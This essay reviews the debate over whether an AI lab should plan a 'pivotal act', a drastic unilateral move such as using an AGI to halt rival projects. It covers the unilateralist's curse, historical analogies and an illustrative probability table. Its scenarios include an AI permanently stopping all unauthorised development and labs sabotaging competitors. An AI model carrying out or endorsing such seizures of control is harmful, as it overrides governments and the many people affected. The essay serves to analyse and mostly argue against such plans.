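Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence before deciding, require a wider margin of benefit before acting alone, or defer to a vote or an existing law. The margin should grow with the number of others who could have acted and didn't. If the five labs voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistaken act would drop from 41% to less than 1%. But a vote only among those capable of acting is biased, because it leaves out anyone who gave up the capability after judging it too dangerous, as well as the millions of people the act would affect. Deferring to the law is simpler for a lab, since sabotaging a competitor is already a crime.

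Agreements that require everyone's consent are also vulnerable to a single mistaken refusal. If a good treaty needs all five labs and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and had to stay because one giantess refused. This supports the pessimists, though it is an argument against requiring unanimity more than against agreements in general.

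*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have done a lot of good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not favour their principle, although they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also assume in their model that everyone involved is acting for the common good, which was not true of the authorities Schindler defied.

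These cases give little support to a drastic act. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would only have washed their hands unnecessarily. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer and another of the post's heroes, made a unilateral decision to hold back when he treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The post also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution. One reader summed up a sensible compromise as "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would let people argue for a drastic act but not carry one out alone.

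### The day after

A drastic act could also work as planned and achieve little. If governments treated the lab as an enemy and rebuilt what it had destroyed, as one of Critch's readers expected, they would probably do so in a hurry. Suppose the act undoes six years of progress, and governments that now see AI as a matter of national survival work one and a half times as fast as the companies did. They will recover the lost progress in four years, with armies in charge and less willingness to talk.

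Time might run short even if nobody rebuilt anything. A LessWrong writer imagines an AI that permanently stops every unauthorised project, with the approval of the UN Security Council. The people in charge then come under pressure to launch a far more powerful AI very soon, so they have to choose its goals in a hurry. One option has an unnoticed flaw and would lead humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations. The writer still counts the first act as pivotal, because another AI would almost certainly have killed everyone without it, but it left much less time for thought than its planners might have hoped.

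The lab might also get the power to act and then not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped develop them, reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it caught up, but the government never did. A lab that also held back would already have frightened its rivals and sped up the race for no benefit.

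### Compared with what?

Wentworth told Critch that listing the problems with unilateral acts doesn't show that anything else would do better. He said that getting all the major governments to carry out an effective act jointly has problems too, and that Critch had not tried to show they were smaller. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act apart from the intentions that would have to come before it, and that no project could prepare for such an act without causing fear and panic at other labs. Wentworth said he understood this, but that the comparison was still necessary.

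He was right about that, and the demand applies to his own side as well. He claimed that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold. No probability can be higher than 100%, so if a unilateral act were a hundred times as likely to succeed as a joint one, the joint one would have at most a 1% chance. Anyone who gives joint action a 5% chance has to reject his claim, however likely they think a unilateral act is to succeed.

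In 2022, there was little to compare a drastic act with. By 2026, people could at least examine MIRI's draft treaty or Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the plan's linchpin. A detailed plan is easier to assess than a vague one, but governments may be no more willing to adopt it.

Another reply to Critch is that a lab doesn't have to plan a drastic act ahead of time to carry one out. If it has a safe AGI and reckless rivals, it can decide then. One commenter thought that the lab's earlier attitude would probably make no difference once the act became possible.

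If that is true, the lab can avoid the harms Critch describes by not forming the intention, which is a reason to follow his advice. But the lab would then have to improvise an extremely dangerous operation, and Bensinger wanted years of open discussion to avoid a last-minute rush. Rivals might also still feel threatened, because they can't see what a lab intends, and a public rule that good people should seize the opportunity when it comes would sound to them much like a plan to act.

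### How good would the act have to be?

A single calculation can combine the two sides' arguments. Suppose, for illustration, that softer means alone would succeed 20% of the time, but that planning a drastic act alienates possible partners and cuts this to 8%. The plan also gives the lab a fallback that works with probability *d* in the 92% of cases where softer means fail. The overall chance of success is then 0.08 + 0.92*d*, which is better than 20% only if *d* is greater than 0.12 / 0.92, or about 13%.

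For the act to work, the lab has to build AGI in time, the AGI has to obey, the act has to stop everyone else, and the stop has to last. If each of these has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have gone well, the chance of all four is just under the 13% needed to break even, so the plan does slightly more harm than good.

The required success rate depends heavily on how likely one thinks softer means are to work. In each row of this table, planning the act reduces the softer means' chance of success by the same proportion as before.

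| Softer means succeed, with no drastic plan | Softer means succeed, with a drastic plan | Success rate the act needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 8% | 13% |
| 60% | 24% | 47% |

A commenter on the Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* said the biggest crux is whether institutions can be persuaded, and the table supports that. For people who expect governments to act, planning a drastic act makes sense only if it would work almost half the time, while for those who have given up on governments, it needs to work only about once in eighty attempts.

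Critch and Wentworth also disagree about how much damage the planning does. If it reduced the chance of softer means succeeding from 20% to 18%, the act would need to work 2.4% of the time to make up for the loss. If a lab could act without planning and succeed 10% of the time, with softer means still at 20%, a planned act would need to succeed about 22% of the time to be worth planning.

The calculation treats *d* as independent of the distrust that planning causes, which probably makes the plan look better than it is. Another commenter on the Forum argued that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. A lab that has alienated governments and other companies would therefore need a more powerful AI to get its way, and a more powerful AI is harder to align. The same commenter pointed out that a shock such as COVID-19 can change officials' priorities,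 and that someone who had already met everyone at the regulator and prepared their trials would have won approval for a vaccine much faster. A lab known to be planning sabotage would struggle to build such relationships.

The calculation also treats every success as equally good. For somebody who thinks a world saved by sabotage and ruled by the saboteurs is worth only half as much as one saved by agreement, the required rate doubles from 13% to 26%. The formula also assumes that a failed act leaves humanity no worse off than if softer means had failed. That may be fair if the alternative is extinction a year later, but not if another year of talks might have succeeded or the rivals' AGI would have turned out to be harmless.

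Even the most pessimistic row of the table isn't enough to justify a plan, because the act still has to work more than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky's opinion of governments would put him in that row or below it, but he thinks nobody currently knows how to align an AGI powerful enough to carry out the act.
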